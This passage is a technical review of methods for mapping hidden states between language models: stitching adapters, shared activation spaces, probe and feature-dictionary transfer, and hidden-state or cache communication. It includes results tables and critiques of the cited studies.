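| Images, 10 classes | 95% | 16% | 80% | 93% | 88% | 92% |
| Images, 100 classes | 76% | 7% | 30% | 71% | 62% | 68% |
| Questions, 6 types | 87% | 20% | 36% | 79% | 74% | 82% |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 topics | 78% | 7% | 16% | 66% | 62% | 66% |

Maiorca and colleagues conclude that the encoders differ mostly by a rotation or reflection, because the orthogonal map did about as well as the affine one. This holds only after they put every coordinate on a common scale, which can already remove some stretching.

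The linear map's weaker scores look strange, because every linear map is also an affine map. The likely reason is that the two maps were fitted differently. The linear map was fitted by least squares, which is least reliable when the number of pairs is about the same as the number of dimensions, as it was here. The affine map was trained gradually, and training may have stopped before the map fitted the noise.

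### Adapters between language models

Chen and colleagues fitted affine maps between middle layers of language models from the same family, using vectors from up to 180,000 web texts. They trained the maps for both directions together, with a penalty to make each undo the other. The receiving model then continued its calculation from the converted vectors. The scores below are losses on new text, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token. Lower is better, and an increase of 0.1 means this probability is typically about 10% lower.

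| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller to larger | Larger to smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 and 160 million weights | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion weights | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The receivers could use the converted vectors, but none of the combinations predicted text better than the smaller model alone. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the weaker model. That explanation fits the map from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, but the other five combinations did clearly worse than the smaller model, so the maps must also have lost information.

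The same maps can transfer tools built for one model to another. A steering vector, for example, is a direction in a model's hidden states that someone strengthens to change the model's behavior. A German steering vector converted from the smaller Gemma model made the larger one answer 83% of English prompts in German, compared with 85% for the larger model's own vector. For Czech, the figures were 0% and 55%. Languages common in the fitting texts generally transferred better. Steering vectors for following instructions also transferred poorly. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the fitting texts lacked the special tokens that mark turns in a chat.

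Gorbett and Jana connected models from different families by converting the sender's final hidden state and passing it to the receiver's output head. The output head is the last step of the network and turns a vector into a score for each token. They fitted the conversion with ridge regression on 4,000 texts and tested it on 100 four-option multiple-choice questions.

| Sender | Output head from | Sender alone | Receiver alone | Combined |
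|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | 70% | 58% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | 58% | 70% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 270M | 70% | 22% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 270M | Qwen2.5 7B | 22% | 70% | 21% |

The combined score depends mostly on the sender, because the sender does nearly all the computation. Gemma 3 270M alone scores no better than guessing, but its output head can still decode the answer that Qwen has computed. This is a much weaker form of compatibility than Chen and colleagues tested, where half of the receiver's layers had to continue the computation. The figures are also imprecise, since a later comparison in the same paper gives 58% instead of 48% for Llama's vectors with Qwen's head.

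Writing whole answers was harder, because errors can accumulate from one token to the next. Two language models rated the answers from 1 to 10. The best combinations scored 3.9 to 4.7. Large models on their own scored 6.5 to 7.1, and a Qwen model with half a billion weights scored 4.0. Senders with fewer than two billion weights produced incoherent text.

Gorbett and Jana found that the share of tokens that two models split identically predicts the quality of the text, with a correlation of 0.90 across 23 pairs of larger models. Tokenizer overlap cannot be the whole explanation, because it is the same in both directions and the scores are not. Mistral-Nemo's vectors scored 4.13 with the head of Qwen2.5 14B, while the reverse pairing scored 1.86.

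They also report that maps between middle layers produced no correct answers, and conclude that linear compatibility exists only in the last one or two layers. But they passed the converted middle-layer vectors straight to the output head, which normally receives final-layer vectors. The receiver's own middle-layer vectors might have failed there too, and they don't report testing this. The result therefore doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, who inserted middle-layer vectors at a middle layer.

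### When the adapter does the task itself

There are two ways to fit an adapter. Direct matching brings the converted vectors as close as possible to the receiver's own vectors for the same inputs. Task-loss matching keeps both models frozen and trains the adapter until the receiver's final output is correct. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) compared the two on image networks trained from different seeds. Task-loss matching gave nearly perfect results in one architecture, while direct matching failed at several layers.

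The higher accuracy may not come from compatible representations. Suppose the sender has already sorted a picture into one of ten classes. An adapter could learn one fixed vector for each class that makes the receiver output that class's label. The combined network would then be as accurate as the sender, even if nothing else in the two models' representations matched.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found signs of this problem. They could connect a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of another and still get high accuracy, although such layers normally have different functions. They suspect that the adapter produces vectors that differ from the receiver's usual inputs but happen to give similar results.

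Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested the idea within single networks, where every layer should be its own best match. With task-loss matching, this was true for only 64% of layers in their convolutional networks and 24% in their vision transformers. Direct matching got 100%, because leaving a layer's vectors unchanged matches them perfectly. The task-loss adapters had started from the direct solution, so training moved them away from it.

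Several controls can show how much the adapter contributes:

- **Fit by direct matching.** The adapter then never sees the correct answers. The maps of Maiorca and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Gorbett and Jana all pass this test.
- **Replace the sender with an untrained network**, as Brito and colleagues did. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, the penalty became large at later layers but stayed small at early ones, so a successful stitch at an early layer proves little. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes the same control as a measure of unwanted learning.
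- **Connect layers that should not match.** If a distant layer works as well as the corresponding one, high accuracy is not evidence of similar representations.
- **Check the converted vectors against the receiver's own.** Balogh and Jelasity train a detector for each layer to recognize vectors outside its normal range.
- **Use a task with many possible answers.** A choice among ten classes conveys at most 3.3 bits. A random string of 20 characters from the copying network's alphabet conveys about 127 bits, far too many for an adapter to cover with a few fixed vectors.

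Direct matching penalizes every difference from the receiver's vectors, even differences that the receiver's later layers ignore. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) proposes, as a compromise, training the adapter to make those later layers respond as they do to the receiver's own vectors, not just to produce the right final answer.

The objection is serious for anyone who claims that two models have learned similar representations. But an engineer, or an outsider trying to read messages meant for another model, can accept an adapter that does part of the task, as long as it keeps working on new kinds of input.

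## Connecting many models through one common space

Connecting n models directly takes n(n − 1) one-way adapters, or 90 for ten models. If each model instead has one adapter into a common space and one out of it, ten models need only 20. A vector then gets from model A to model B through A's inward adapter and B's outward adapter. Adding an eleventh model takes two more adapters, compared with 20 more if the models are connected directly. The disadvantage is that no adapter is fitted to a particular pair of models, and one space has to suit them all.

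### Averaging the models' coordinates

The simplest common space is an average of the models' representations. Generalized Procrustes analysis rotates each model's vectors to match a reference set, replaces the reference with the average of the rotated vectors, and repeats both steps until the average stops changing. *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* (2026) applies this to three or more neural networks and notes that adding a new model requires fitting only one map, from that model to the shared reference.

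Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, tried the method on five small language models from different developers, including Mamba, which uses no attention. They averaged each text's final-layer vectors over its tokens, then tested whether they could use a text's vector from one model to find the same text among 32 candidates from another. The common space succeeded 91% to 93% of the time, compared with 82% to 85% for separate linear maps between pairs of models. The pairwise maps were at a disadvantage because each was fitted on only 128 texts, while the vectors had 1,536 or 2,048 numbers. In the middle layers, the pairwise maps did better, succeeding 56% to 67% of the time, compared with 26% to 40% for the common space. A common space fitted on ordinary prose also worked poorly for mathematical expressions, with a 30% success rate among ten candidates.

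### The Universal Activation Bus

A common space for middle layers therefore needs more flexible maps and much more text. Kim, Mun and Han (2026) built one, the Universal Activation Bus, in *One Adapter Pair per Model*. They started with four source models of 1.7 to 4 billion weights (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B) and took vectors from halfway up each model at 1.42 million matched positions, mostly in web text. At a matched position, all four tokenizers end a token, so the four vectors taken there reflect the same text.

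A vector h enters the common space as z, and leaves it as h′:

z = F(A·N(h))

h′ = N⁻¹(B·G(z))

N is a normalization step that Kim and colleagues calculate once for each model. It shifts and rescales every coordinate to an average of zero and a spread of one. It then whitens the vectors, which means stretching and shrinking the space until the vectors vary about equally in all directions. If two models' vectors differed by an invertible linear map, exact whitening would leave only a rotation or reflection between them. Kim and colleagues only partly whiten the directions in which the vectors vary least, to avoid amplifying noise.

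A and B are the model's own linear adapters, which convert between its vector length and the 3,072 numbers of the common space. F and G are small neural networks that all the models share. Training leaves the language models unchanged and adjusts only A, B, F and G to reduce three losses:

- The self-reconstruction loss is the squared difference between a model's vector and the same vector after a round trip through the common space.
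- The cross-reconstruction loss sends model A's vector in, takes it out in model B's coordinates, and compares it with B's own vector for the same text.
- The alignment loss, with a tenth of the weight of the others, brings different models' vectors for the same text close together inside the space.

The third loss works like a multiple-choice question. For a batch of 4,096 texts, let zᵢ be one model's vector for text i in the common space and wⱼ another model's vector for text j. The probability assigned to the right match is

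pᵢ = exp(cos(zᵢ, wᵢ)/0.07) / Σⱼ exp(cos(zᵢ, wⱼ)/0.07)

and the loss is −log pᵢ. If the right match has a cosine similarity of 0.9 and all the others 0.2, pᵢ is about 84%. Reconstruction alone would not guarantee this closeness, because two distant points in the space could both decode to the right vector.

### How a new model joins

After training, Kim and colleagues freeze F, G and all existing adapters. To add a model, they average the source models' common-space vectors for each text and use this average as a target. They train only the new model's A and B, to reach the target and to reconstruct the new model's own vectors. This training uses unlabeled text and leaves every existing conversion unchanged.

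They tested the space with 3,600 positions from new documents. When they trained five models together, including OLMo-2-7B, they could use a vector from one model to find the same position in another 99.8% to 100% of the time. When they added OLMo to a frozen space built from the other four, the rate was 99.6% to 99.7%. Most wrong candidates came from different documents, which makes them easy to reject. On a second set of 3,600 texts, with 400 on each of nine themes, the right text ranked first 61% to 79% of the time and in the top ten 80% to 91%.

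The results for OLMo show that finding a match is also easier than recovering a vector. In the last column, 1 means perfect recovery, 0 means no better than always predicting the average vector, and a negative score means worse.

| Matched positions used for joining | Right match found | Variance explained after a round trip |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 88.4–89.5% | −0.55 |
| 10,000 | 99.6% | 0.70 |
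| 100,000 | 99.6–99.7% | 0.73 |

With 3,000 positions, OLMo could find most matches but could not recover its own vectors at all. (That run also used smaller batches, so the number of positions may not be the only cause.)

More text would probably not raise OLMo's score much, because its vectors have 4,096 numbers and the common space has 3,072. If whitening gave every direction equal variance, the space could hold at most 3,072/4,096, or 75%, of the variance. The same calculation gives 86% for Qwen2.5-7B and 60% for Qwen3-14B, whose measured scores are 83% and 59%. Kim and colleagues describe the link between score and vector length only as a trend, but the close fit suggests that a wider common space would recover most of the missing variance. The missing variance has little effect on prediction, since OLMo's next-token loss rose by only 0.04 when it continued from its own reconstructed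 vector.

### Models that did not fit

Kim and colleagues screened nine candidate models by fitting a linear map between each one and Llama-3.2-3B on 40,000 positions. They kept a candidate if the converted vectors were matched correctly among 4,096 options more than half the time. Four candidates passed, scoring 98.6% to 99.6%. The other five (Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B) scored 0.1% to 4.7%. Using Qwen as the reference divided the candidates the same way.

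The near-perfect matching therefore applies to models already known to match well. Ten further models were added to the frozen space without difficulty, but all came from the same families as the four source models. OLMo is the only added model from another family, and it had also passed the screening.

The cause of the rejections is unclear. Gorbett and Jana attribute Gemma's poor compatibility with other families to its tokenizer, which splits fewer than 23% of tokens at the same positions. The procedure may also be at fault. With 40,000 examples, a map between unrelated vectors should have an explained variance close to zero, but the map from Apertus to Llama scored −1.33. A few extreme vectors could cause this.

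A rejected model may still fit a less demanding common space. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, described vectors by their similarity to 300 anchor prompts. They compared the directions that represent ten properties, such as toxicity or sentiment, in five model families. The average cosine similarity was 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, and 0.19 between those four and Gemma. So Mistral and Phi fit this space, although the Phi model was a different version. This test is much easier than picking one text out of 4,096, because the models only have to agree on ten averaged directions.

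### Continuing from another model's state

Kim and colleagues tested whether a receiver can compute with a translated vector. They gave two models the same text, translated the sender's middle-layer state at the last token through the common space, and replaced the receiver's own state at that position with the result. The receiver's upper layers then predicted the next token. The test used 1,000 texts for each of the 20 sender-receiver pairs among five models.

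With a translated state inserted, the receiver's prediction matched its normal one 72% to 88% of the time. Without any swap, two different models agreed on 59% to 67% of tokens. The average probability of the correct token hardly changed for four of the receivers, while OLMo's loss rose by 0.27 to 0.38. In a separate test, replacing the middle-layer state with zeros raised the loss by 4.5 to 8.7. The middle-layer state therefore strongly affects the prediction, and the receiver can continue from a translated state almost as well as from its own. Kim and colleagues do not report the stronger control of inserting a translated state from a different text.

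The receiver also determines most of the output. The output matched the sender's prediction about as often as the two models agree on their own. When the prompt asked which AI model was answering, Qwen's upper layers, continuing from a Llama state, produced "I am Qwen". In Gorbett and Jana's experiments, by contrast, the score depended mostly on the sender. Here the receiver supplies half the layers and all the stored keys and values for earlier tokens. The cross-reconstruction loss also trains the translated state to resemble the receiver's own state, so a perfect translation would leave the receiver's output unchanged.

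This result is limited for communication because the receiver had already processed the same text, so the translated state gave it no new information. Kim and colleagues also cite a negative result from a separate attempt to transfer states between Pythia models.

### Reusing tools that inspect hidden states

A common space is also useful to people who study or monitor models. Their tools usually work only in one model's coordinates, so each new model requires new tools. They can instead train a tool once on the shared vectors, or use the common space to convert a new model's vectors into the coordinates an existing tool uses.

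#### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that detects a property, such as a harmful request, from a hidden state. Kim and colleagues trained probes for nine properties on the four source models' shared vectors and applied them unchanged to OLMo. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The average score was 0.959 on OLMo, compared with 0.966 on the source models and 0.963 for probes trained separately in each source model's own coordinates. For four of the properties, positive and negative examples came from different datasets, so those probes may partly detect the source of a text. For sentiment and emotion, where positive and negative examples came from the same dataset, the probes scored 0.97 and 0.86 on OLMo.

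Probes transfer less well when the property they detect depends on how a particular model behaves. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, moved probes between six models with rotations fitted on 600 sentences. On three tasks where the prompt alone determines the label, simple probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their advantage over guessing. A sycophancy probe, which predicts whether a model will change its answer to agree with the user, fell from 0.78 to 0.71, partly because the same prompt can sway one model and not another.

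Alpman and Altun also found that maps that fit the example sentences better transferred probes less well than rotations did, because those maps shrank directions the probes needed. Depending on the task, a transferred probe performed about as well as one trained on 4 to 57 labeled examples from the new model. They therefore recommend training a new probe whenever the original labeled texts are still available. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) avoids fitting a map by training probes on similarities to anchors. Alpman and Altun's rotations did better than an earlier method of this kind.

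#### Feature dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder breaks a hidden state into a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers label the features, for example "nationalities" or "cardinal numbers". Chen and colleagues used a fitted map to transfer such dictionaries between two models. Using the transferred dictionaries as a starting point for further training cut the compute it needed by up to half.

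Kim and colleagues instead trained one dictionary of 32,768 features on the shared vectors, with 32 active at a time. For the same text, two models typically had about 24 of their 32 active features in common. This was also true of pairs that included OLMo, which was not used to train the dictionary. Kim and colleagues report that the dictionary keeps 94% to 99% of the usefulness of dictionaries made for single models. This measure is lenient because 0% corresponds to replacing the state with zeros, which does severe damage. The shared dictionary raised the next-token loss by 0.19 to 0.40, two to six times as much as the single-model dictionaries did.

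*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) uses one dictionary of features as the common space. Each model has its own map into and out of the dictionary, and training encourages all models to use the same features for the same text. Across four models of about a billion weights, including a Gemma-3 model, the shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did. New models can join after the dictionary is frozen, and feature labels written for one model often fit the others. However, the features' effects on output had a correlation of only about 0.5 between models, so a shared label does not mean that two models use a feature in the same way.

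#### Descriptions in words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that describes a hidden state in ordinary language. One part turns the vector into text, and another learns to rebuild the vector from that text. Kim and colleagues took a published version for Qwen2.5-7B, connected Qwen to the common space, and converted other models' vectors into Qwen's coordinates.

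They then trained a classifier to recognize the nine themes from descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's own vectors. It was right 95% of the time on new descriptions of that model's vectors, 88% to 94% for the four source models, and 85% for OLMo. Most of the errors on OLMo were in sentiment, where the classifier recognized only 6% of cases. The shared probe could detect sentiment in OLMo, so the information was probably lost during conversion or description.

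Recognizing a theme does not show that the details are right, and Kim and colleagues note that names and other specifics sometimes changed. Even without conversion, such tools add details that the text does not support. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that this increases as training continues. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) also found that long training can make the tools worse at some auditing tasks, though their extensions reduced the number of false claims.

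In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) keep one describing model and train a new adapter for each model and layer it describes. The adapter turns a hidden state into vectors that the describing model takes in place of token embeddings. The describing model then answers questions about the original text, such as what a person's profession is, without seeing the text. A Qwen model with only a new adapter scored 0.346 on a measure of similarity to the correct answers when describing Llama-3.1-8B's vectors. Two earlier methods, in which Llama describes its own vectors, scored 0.362 and 0.370.

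These scores can't be compared with the 85% to 94% for the Bus, because one test compares the wording of answers and the other sorts descriptions into nine themes. The Bus needs less work for each new model, since one adapter pair trained on unlabeled text gives access to every connected tool. Zhao and colleagues' adapters work with only one tool, but they also work for Gemma-3-4B, which failed the Bus's screening test. Gemma's middle layers therefore contain information that another model can use, even though a linear map could not match them to Llama's.

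## Sending hidden states and attention caches between language models

Liu sorts 18 methods for sending hidden states and attention caches between language models by what they send, which layers they connect and how the receiver merges the message with its own state. A builder must also decide whether to train anything and whether the two models share weights. Weight sharing matters most for interpreting a result. Many systems described as multi-agent run copies of one model with different instructions, so their gains aren't evidence that separately trained models can use each other's internal states.

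The smallest message is a single vector, as in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, where Ramesh and Li (2025) copy one middle-layer state from one model into another, which they call grafting. In *StateBridge*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) send the last-layer states of 64 tokens. Interlat, a system by Du and colleagues, sends those of a whole written plan. In *The Bicameral Model*, by Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu (2026), two models exchange middle-layer states while they write.

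Other systems send the key-value cache. LatentMAS, an earlier system that Peng and colleagues use as a baseline, passes it between copies of one model. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) converts it for a different model, as do Rossi and colleagues. *See What I See, Know What I Think* does the same with dense cache alignment. *LatentPort* (Villani, 2026) also transfers a second kind of memory that some newer models have.

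| System | What it sends | Where the message enters | Trained or fitted part | Weights of sender and receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | Key-value cache | The cache at every layer | None | Same |
| StateBridge | Last-layer states of 64 tokens | Before the prompt, as if they were token embeddings | A rotation calculated from the message | Same |
| Bicameral Model | Middle-layer states, token by token | A middle layer | Translation networks and gates | Same |
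| Interlat | Last-layer states of a whole plan | Among the token embeddings | An adapter and the receiver | Two versions of one model |
| Activation grafting | One middle-layer state | The same layer, at the last token | None, or a linear map | Same in some tests, different in others |
| Cache-to-Cache | Key-value cache | Added to the receiver's own cache | Large adapter | Different |
| Latent Cache Flow | A compressed summary of the cache | The receiver's cache | Small adapter | Different |
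| Dense cache alignment | Key-value cache | The receiver's cache | Adapter | Different |
| LatentPort | Key-value cache and recurrent memory | In place of the receiver's memory | Linear maps and a small correction | Different sizes from one family |

Results also depend on whether the receiver has already read the sender's input. *See What I See, Know What I Think* shows this with a Qwen3-4B model that receives its own cache, which has 288 parts. When the receiver could also see the question, deleting all but ten selected parts lowered its accuracy on grade-school math problems only from 91.7% to 88.3%, and ten random parts worked equally well. When it could not see the question, accuracy was still low with 150 parts. A high score from a receiver that has the question is therefore weak evidence of how much of the message it can read.

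### StateBridge and copies of one model

Even an exact copy of the sender can't use last-layer states as input without conversion, because its first layer was trained on token embeddings. Peng and colleagues found that in Qwen3-4B, the average last-layer state is about 140 times as long as the average token embedding. LatentMAS avoids this problem by putting each cache entry back into the layer it came from. StateBridge converts the states in seven steps.

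1. The sender writes its message, and the software keeps the last-layer states of the final 64 tokens.
2. It looks up the token embeddings of the same 64 tokens. This provides 64 paired examples without any extra data.
3. It centers and whitens both sets, then finds the best rotation from the states to the embeddings by Procrustes alignment.
4. It undoes the whitening, using the average and spread of the embeddings.
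5. It rescales each vector to the average length of an embedding in the vocabulary.
6. It moves each vector 30% of the way toward the nearest embedding in the vocabulary.
7. It places the 64 vectors before the receiver's prompt.

Peng and colleagues tested this on a chain of four agents that plan, criticize, refine and decide. All four had the same weights in every test. The table shows average scores on question answering, mathematics and programming.

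| Model | One agent | Text messages | LatentMAS | StateBridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.6% | 78.9% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.9% | 78.1% | 76.4% | 81.0% |
| OLMo3-7B-Think | 71.8% | 73.9% | 55.1% | 76.7% |

(The 8B and 32B models also took three harder tests, so their rows are not comparable with the others.)

The 2.4-point lead for Qwen3-4B is small compared with how much the scores fluctuate. Changing the 30% in step 6 to 20% or 40% lowered one programming score from 75.9% to 69.3% or 72.2%, respectively. Peng and colleagues attribute LatentMAS's low score on OLMo3 to differences in layer structure between model families, but no cache passes between families in this test, so the cause must be something else.

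Replacing the rotation with ridge regression lowered the Qwen3-4B average from 82.4% to 74.9%. Peng and colleagues explain that ridge regression distorts the distances between the states, which carry meaning that the tokens alone do not.

Their formulas don't support this explanation if the software applies them to one message at a time. Whitening 64 states with thousands of dimensions makes them all equally far apart, however they were arranged before. A rotation can then match the whitened states to the whitened embeddings almost exactly, and step 4 turns them back into the embeddings of the message's own tokens. The receiver would get little more than the last 64 tokens of text. Ridge regression on so few pairs should also reproduce those embeddings, so the formulas can't explain the gap of 7.5 points either. Peng and colleagues mention calculating the alignment once per batch, and more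 of the original states could survive if a batch pools thousands of tokens from many messages. Their ablation tests don't include the obvious check, which is to send the plain embeddings of the same 64 tokens.

They also describe a case in which the receiver restated a medical plan from 16 vectors and used the term "koilonychia", which did not appear in the corresponding 16 tokens. But those tokens named Plummer-Vinson syndrome, and koilonychia is one of its textbook signs, so the receiver could have supplied the word on its own.

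### Trained parts that learn to read the messages

Interlat's sender is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and its receiver starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Base, from which the Instruct version was fine-tuned. Du and colleagues train the receiver together with an adapter made of an attention layer and a projection. During training, they replace a random share of each message's hidden states with ordinary token embeddings, so the receiver can learn the new format gradually. They also reward the receiver for responding differently to the right message than to a message from another task.

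They tested the system on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks.

| Message | Success on seen tasks | Success on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of the plan | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| The same plan as text | 64.3% | 62.4% |
| Hidden states from another task | 61.4% | 61.9% |
| None | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| Hidden states, without the adapter | 4.1% | 4.5% |

The method fails almost completely without the adapter, which shows that a close relationship between the models is not enough when last-layer states enter at the input. The difference in length that Peng and colleagues measured may partly explain the failure.

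The advantage over text is less certain. A receiver that Du and colleagues trained specifically on text plans succeeded on 67.1% of seen tasks and 64.9% of unseen ones. Hidden states were only half a point better on the unseen tasks, a difference of less than one task out of 134. The drop in success when messages came from another task suggests that the receiver uses their content, but its training rewarded it for reacting to such messages. Rotating the messages at random lowered success to 57.9% on seen tasks but only to 63.7% on unseen ones.

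The Bicameral Model connects two frozen copies of one model that run side by side. The primary copy answers the user, and the auxiliary copy can use a tool such as a calculator. At chosen layers, each copy's state changes to

(1 − g) × own state + g × f(other copy's state)

Here f is a small trained network that translates the state, and g is a gate between 0 and 1 that another small network calculates from the receiving copy's state. When g = 0, the other copy has no effect on the receiving copy. If the user asks for 564 × 848, the auxiliary copy doesn't receive the question as text, so it has to get the numbers from the primary copy's hidden states to write the calculator call. The result, 478272, appears in the auxiliary copy's text, and the primary copy can get it only from the auxiliary copy's hidden states.

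| Task (two copies of one small model) | One copy, no tool | Coupled copies with tool | Two agents using text and the same tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, with a calculator | 37.7% | 95.7% | 98.4% |
| Logic puzzles, with a constraint solver | 37.5% | 64.7% | 29.3% and 31.6% (two runs) |
| Grade-school word problems, with a calculator | 50.0% | 36.2% | 46.7% |

The arithmetic result is good evidence that the hidden states carry exact content, since an adapter could not store the answers to so many possible problems. Removing the calculator from the trained pair cut accuracy to 29.2%. Passing text worked slightly better on arithmetic, and Flamant and colleagues note that a calculator call is short and easy to write out. In the logic puzzles, the solver returns a whole table, which the text version's primary agent sometimes copied incorrectly. The drop on word problems shows that the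 coupling can disrupt reasoning the model already does well. Flamant and colleagues leave open whether the design can transfer abilities between different models.

### Converting caches between different models

Fu and colleagues first tested a single model. They placed worked examples before a question, let the model process everything, and then deleted the examples' cache entries. The remaining entries covered only the question, but the model had computed them with the examples in view. Accuracy rose from 58.4% to 62.3%, close to the 63.4% the model reached when the examples' entries were kept. A cache can therefore hold more useful information without getting longer.

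Cache-to-Cache tries to get this benefit from a second model. Both models read the same question, and the receiver's cache at layer n becomes

Cₙ + Fₙ(Cₙ, Sₘ)

Cₙ contains the receiver's own keys and values, and Sₘ contains the sender's at the matching layer m. Fu and colleagues match the models' last layers first and work backward. They pair each receiver token with the sender token that covers most of its text if the tokenizers differ.

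Fₙ is a trained network called a fuser. It combines the two caches and weights each attention unit's contribution according to the input, and it has a gate that can switch off the whole layer's contribution. The fuser's output is added to Cₙ, so the receiver keeps its own information. Fu and colleagues freeze both models and train the fusers to make the receiver predict the right answers.

The tests connected models with different weights, including some from different families. Average accuracy was 6.4% to 14.2% higher than for the individual models and about 3% to 5% higher than with text messages. For one pair of models with about half a billion weights each, an answer took 0.45 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds using text, of which 1.3 seconds went to writing the message.

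These gains don't seem to carry over to larger models. *See What I See, Know What I Think* retested Cache-to-Cache on six pairings of Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. On grade-school math problems, all six pairings scored lower than the receiver alone. When the receiver was not given the question, accuracy was below 2%. This is unsurprising because the fuser adds the sender's entry for each token to the receiver's entry for the same token, so it depends on both models being given the same text.

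#### Smaller adapters and different contexts

Latent Cache Flow, by Rossi and colleagues, translates keys and values together and compresses them. In early experiments where both models had the same context, its 13-megabyte adapter could be more accurate than a 956-megabyte Cache-to-Cache adapter. When the models have different contexts, the system sends a summary of the information the receiver lacks instead of one entry per token. Rossi and colleagues report 23% higher accuracy than with text in that setting.

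Dense cache alignment keeps the whole cache and trains the adapter to produce a version that the receiver can use instead of reading the text itself. The adapter first removes the sender's position signal from the keys. It then pairs layers at similar relative depths, uses a separate small neural network to convert each group of keys and values, and adds the receiver's position signal. In the first of two training phases, the adapter learns to reproduce the cache that the receiver would have computed from the same text. In the second, it learns to make the receiver answer correctly, and the receiver sees the question in only half of the examples.

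The table shows the receiver's accuracy when it had only the message and when it read the question without a message. The sender and receiver have different weights in every row.

| Sender and receiver | Math: cache | Math: text | Math: question, no message | General knowledge: cache | General knowledge: text | General knowledge: question, no message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-4B | 91.4% | 28.0% | 82.4% | 77.1% | 25.2% | 65.0% |
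| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-14B | 82.3% | 56.8% | 83.7% | 62.9% | 23.1% | 71.8% |
| Mistral-7B to Qwen3-4B | 65.0% | 62.2% | 82.4% | 55.7% | 61.5% | 65.0% |

This is strong evidence that a model can read another model's cache through an adapter, because the receiver had no other access to the question. The comparison with text is less informative. Text messages between the Qwen models did no better than guessing on the four-option general-knowledge questions, perhaps because the messages often left out the options. Forwarding the question itself would have given the receiver everything it needed, and compared with that, the cache did better on general knowledge in three of the six Qwen pairings and worse in the other three. The math comparison also favors the adapter, which was trained on problems from the same collection. The results for Mistral and Qwen suggest that transfer between model families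 is harder.

In another test, two senders each read one document before a third agent, the receiver, got a question that needed both. With two 8-billion-parameter senders and a 4-billion-parameter receiver, answers were exactly correct 56% of the time when the senders passed converted caches and 24% when they forwarded their full documents as text. The forwarded text included everything in the documents, so lost detail can't explain the gap. The adapter had been trained on this task, and much of the gap may come from it learning the expected form of the answers.

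The messages in dense alignment are large, averaging 27 to 30 megabytes, compared with 3 to 4 kilobytes for text.

### Handing a conversation to a larger model

Some newer language models use attention in only a few of their layers. The rest are recurrent layers, which keep a fixed-size memory and update it with every token instead of storing an entry for each token as attention layers do. Villani's LatentPort transfers both kinds of memory from Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.5-9B. Each model has 24 recurrent layers and eight attention layers. The hidden states have 2,560 numbers in the smaller model and 4,096 in the larger one, but the recurrent memories have the same shape.

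The smaller model reads 4,096 tokens. Linear maps fitted by ridge regression convert its keys and values, and the software copies its recurrent memory unchanged. A trained correction with 434,176 parameters then adjusts both. The larger model continues from the next token without reading the earlier text. Villani measured the larger model's loss on the next 64 tokens in each of 64 web documents.

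| Model and memory | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Larger model, after reading the text itself | 1.913 |
| Larger model, corrected handover | 1.989 |
| Larger model, handover without the correction | 2.018 |
| Smaller model, continuing by itself | 2.042 |
| Larger model, without the earlier text | 2.842 |
| Larger model, handover from another document | 3.178 |

Reading the text lowered the larger model's loss by 0.929, and the corrected handover lowered it by 0.853, or 91.8% as much. A handover from another document was worse than no memory, so the larger model was using the specific content of the handover.

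The recurrent memory was essential. In an earlier experiment on books, converting only the keys and values lowered the loss from 3.246 to 3.115, and adding the recurrent memory lowered it to about 2.3. Copying that memory worked better than converting it with fitted maps, even though the maps' outputs were closer to the larger model's own values. Villani suggests that the two models partly share coordinates, possibly because of a common training recipe, but did not test the cause. Copying might not work as well between models from unrelated training runs.

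The larger model always received the correct previous tokens during the test, which keeps small errors from accumulating. Villani did not test free writing, the opposite direction or any other pair. The handover also recovered less than 95%, the study's own threshold for being nearly as good as reading the text.

### Grafting without a fitted map

Ramesh and Li's results seem to show that an adapter isn't always needed. They run the sender up to layer 26 and take its state at the last token of the prompt. They then replace the receiver's last-token state at layer 26 with this state, and the receiver continues from there. They report that this works without a fitted map, even for models from different families.

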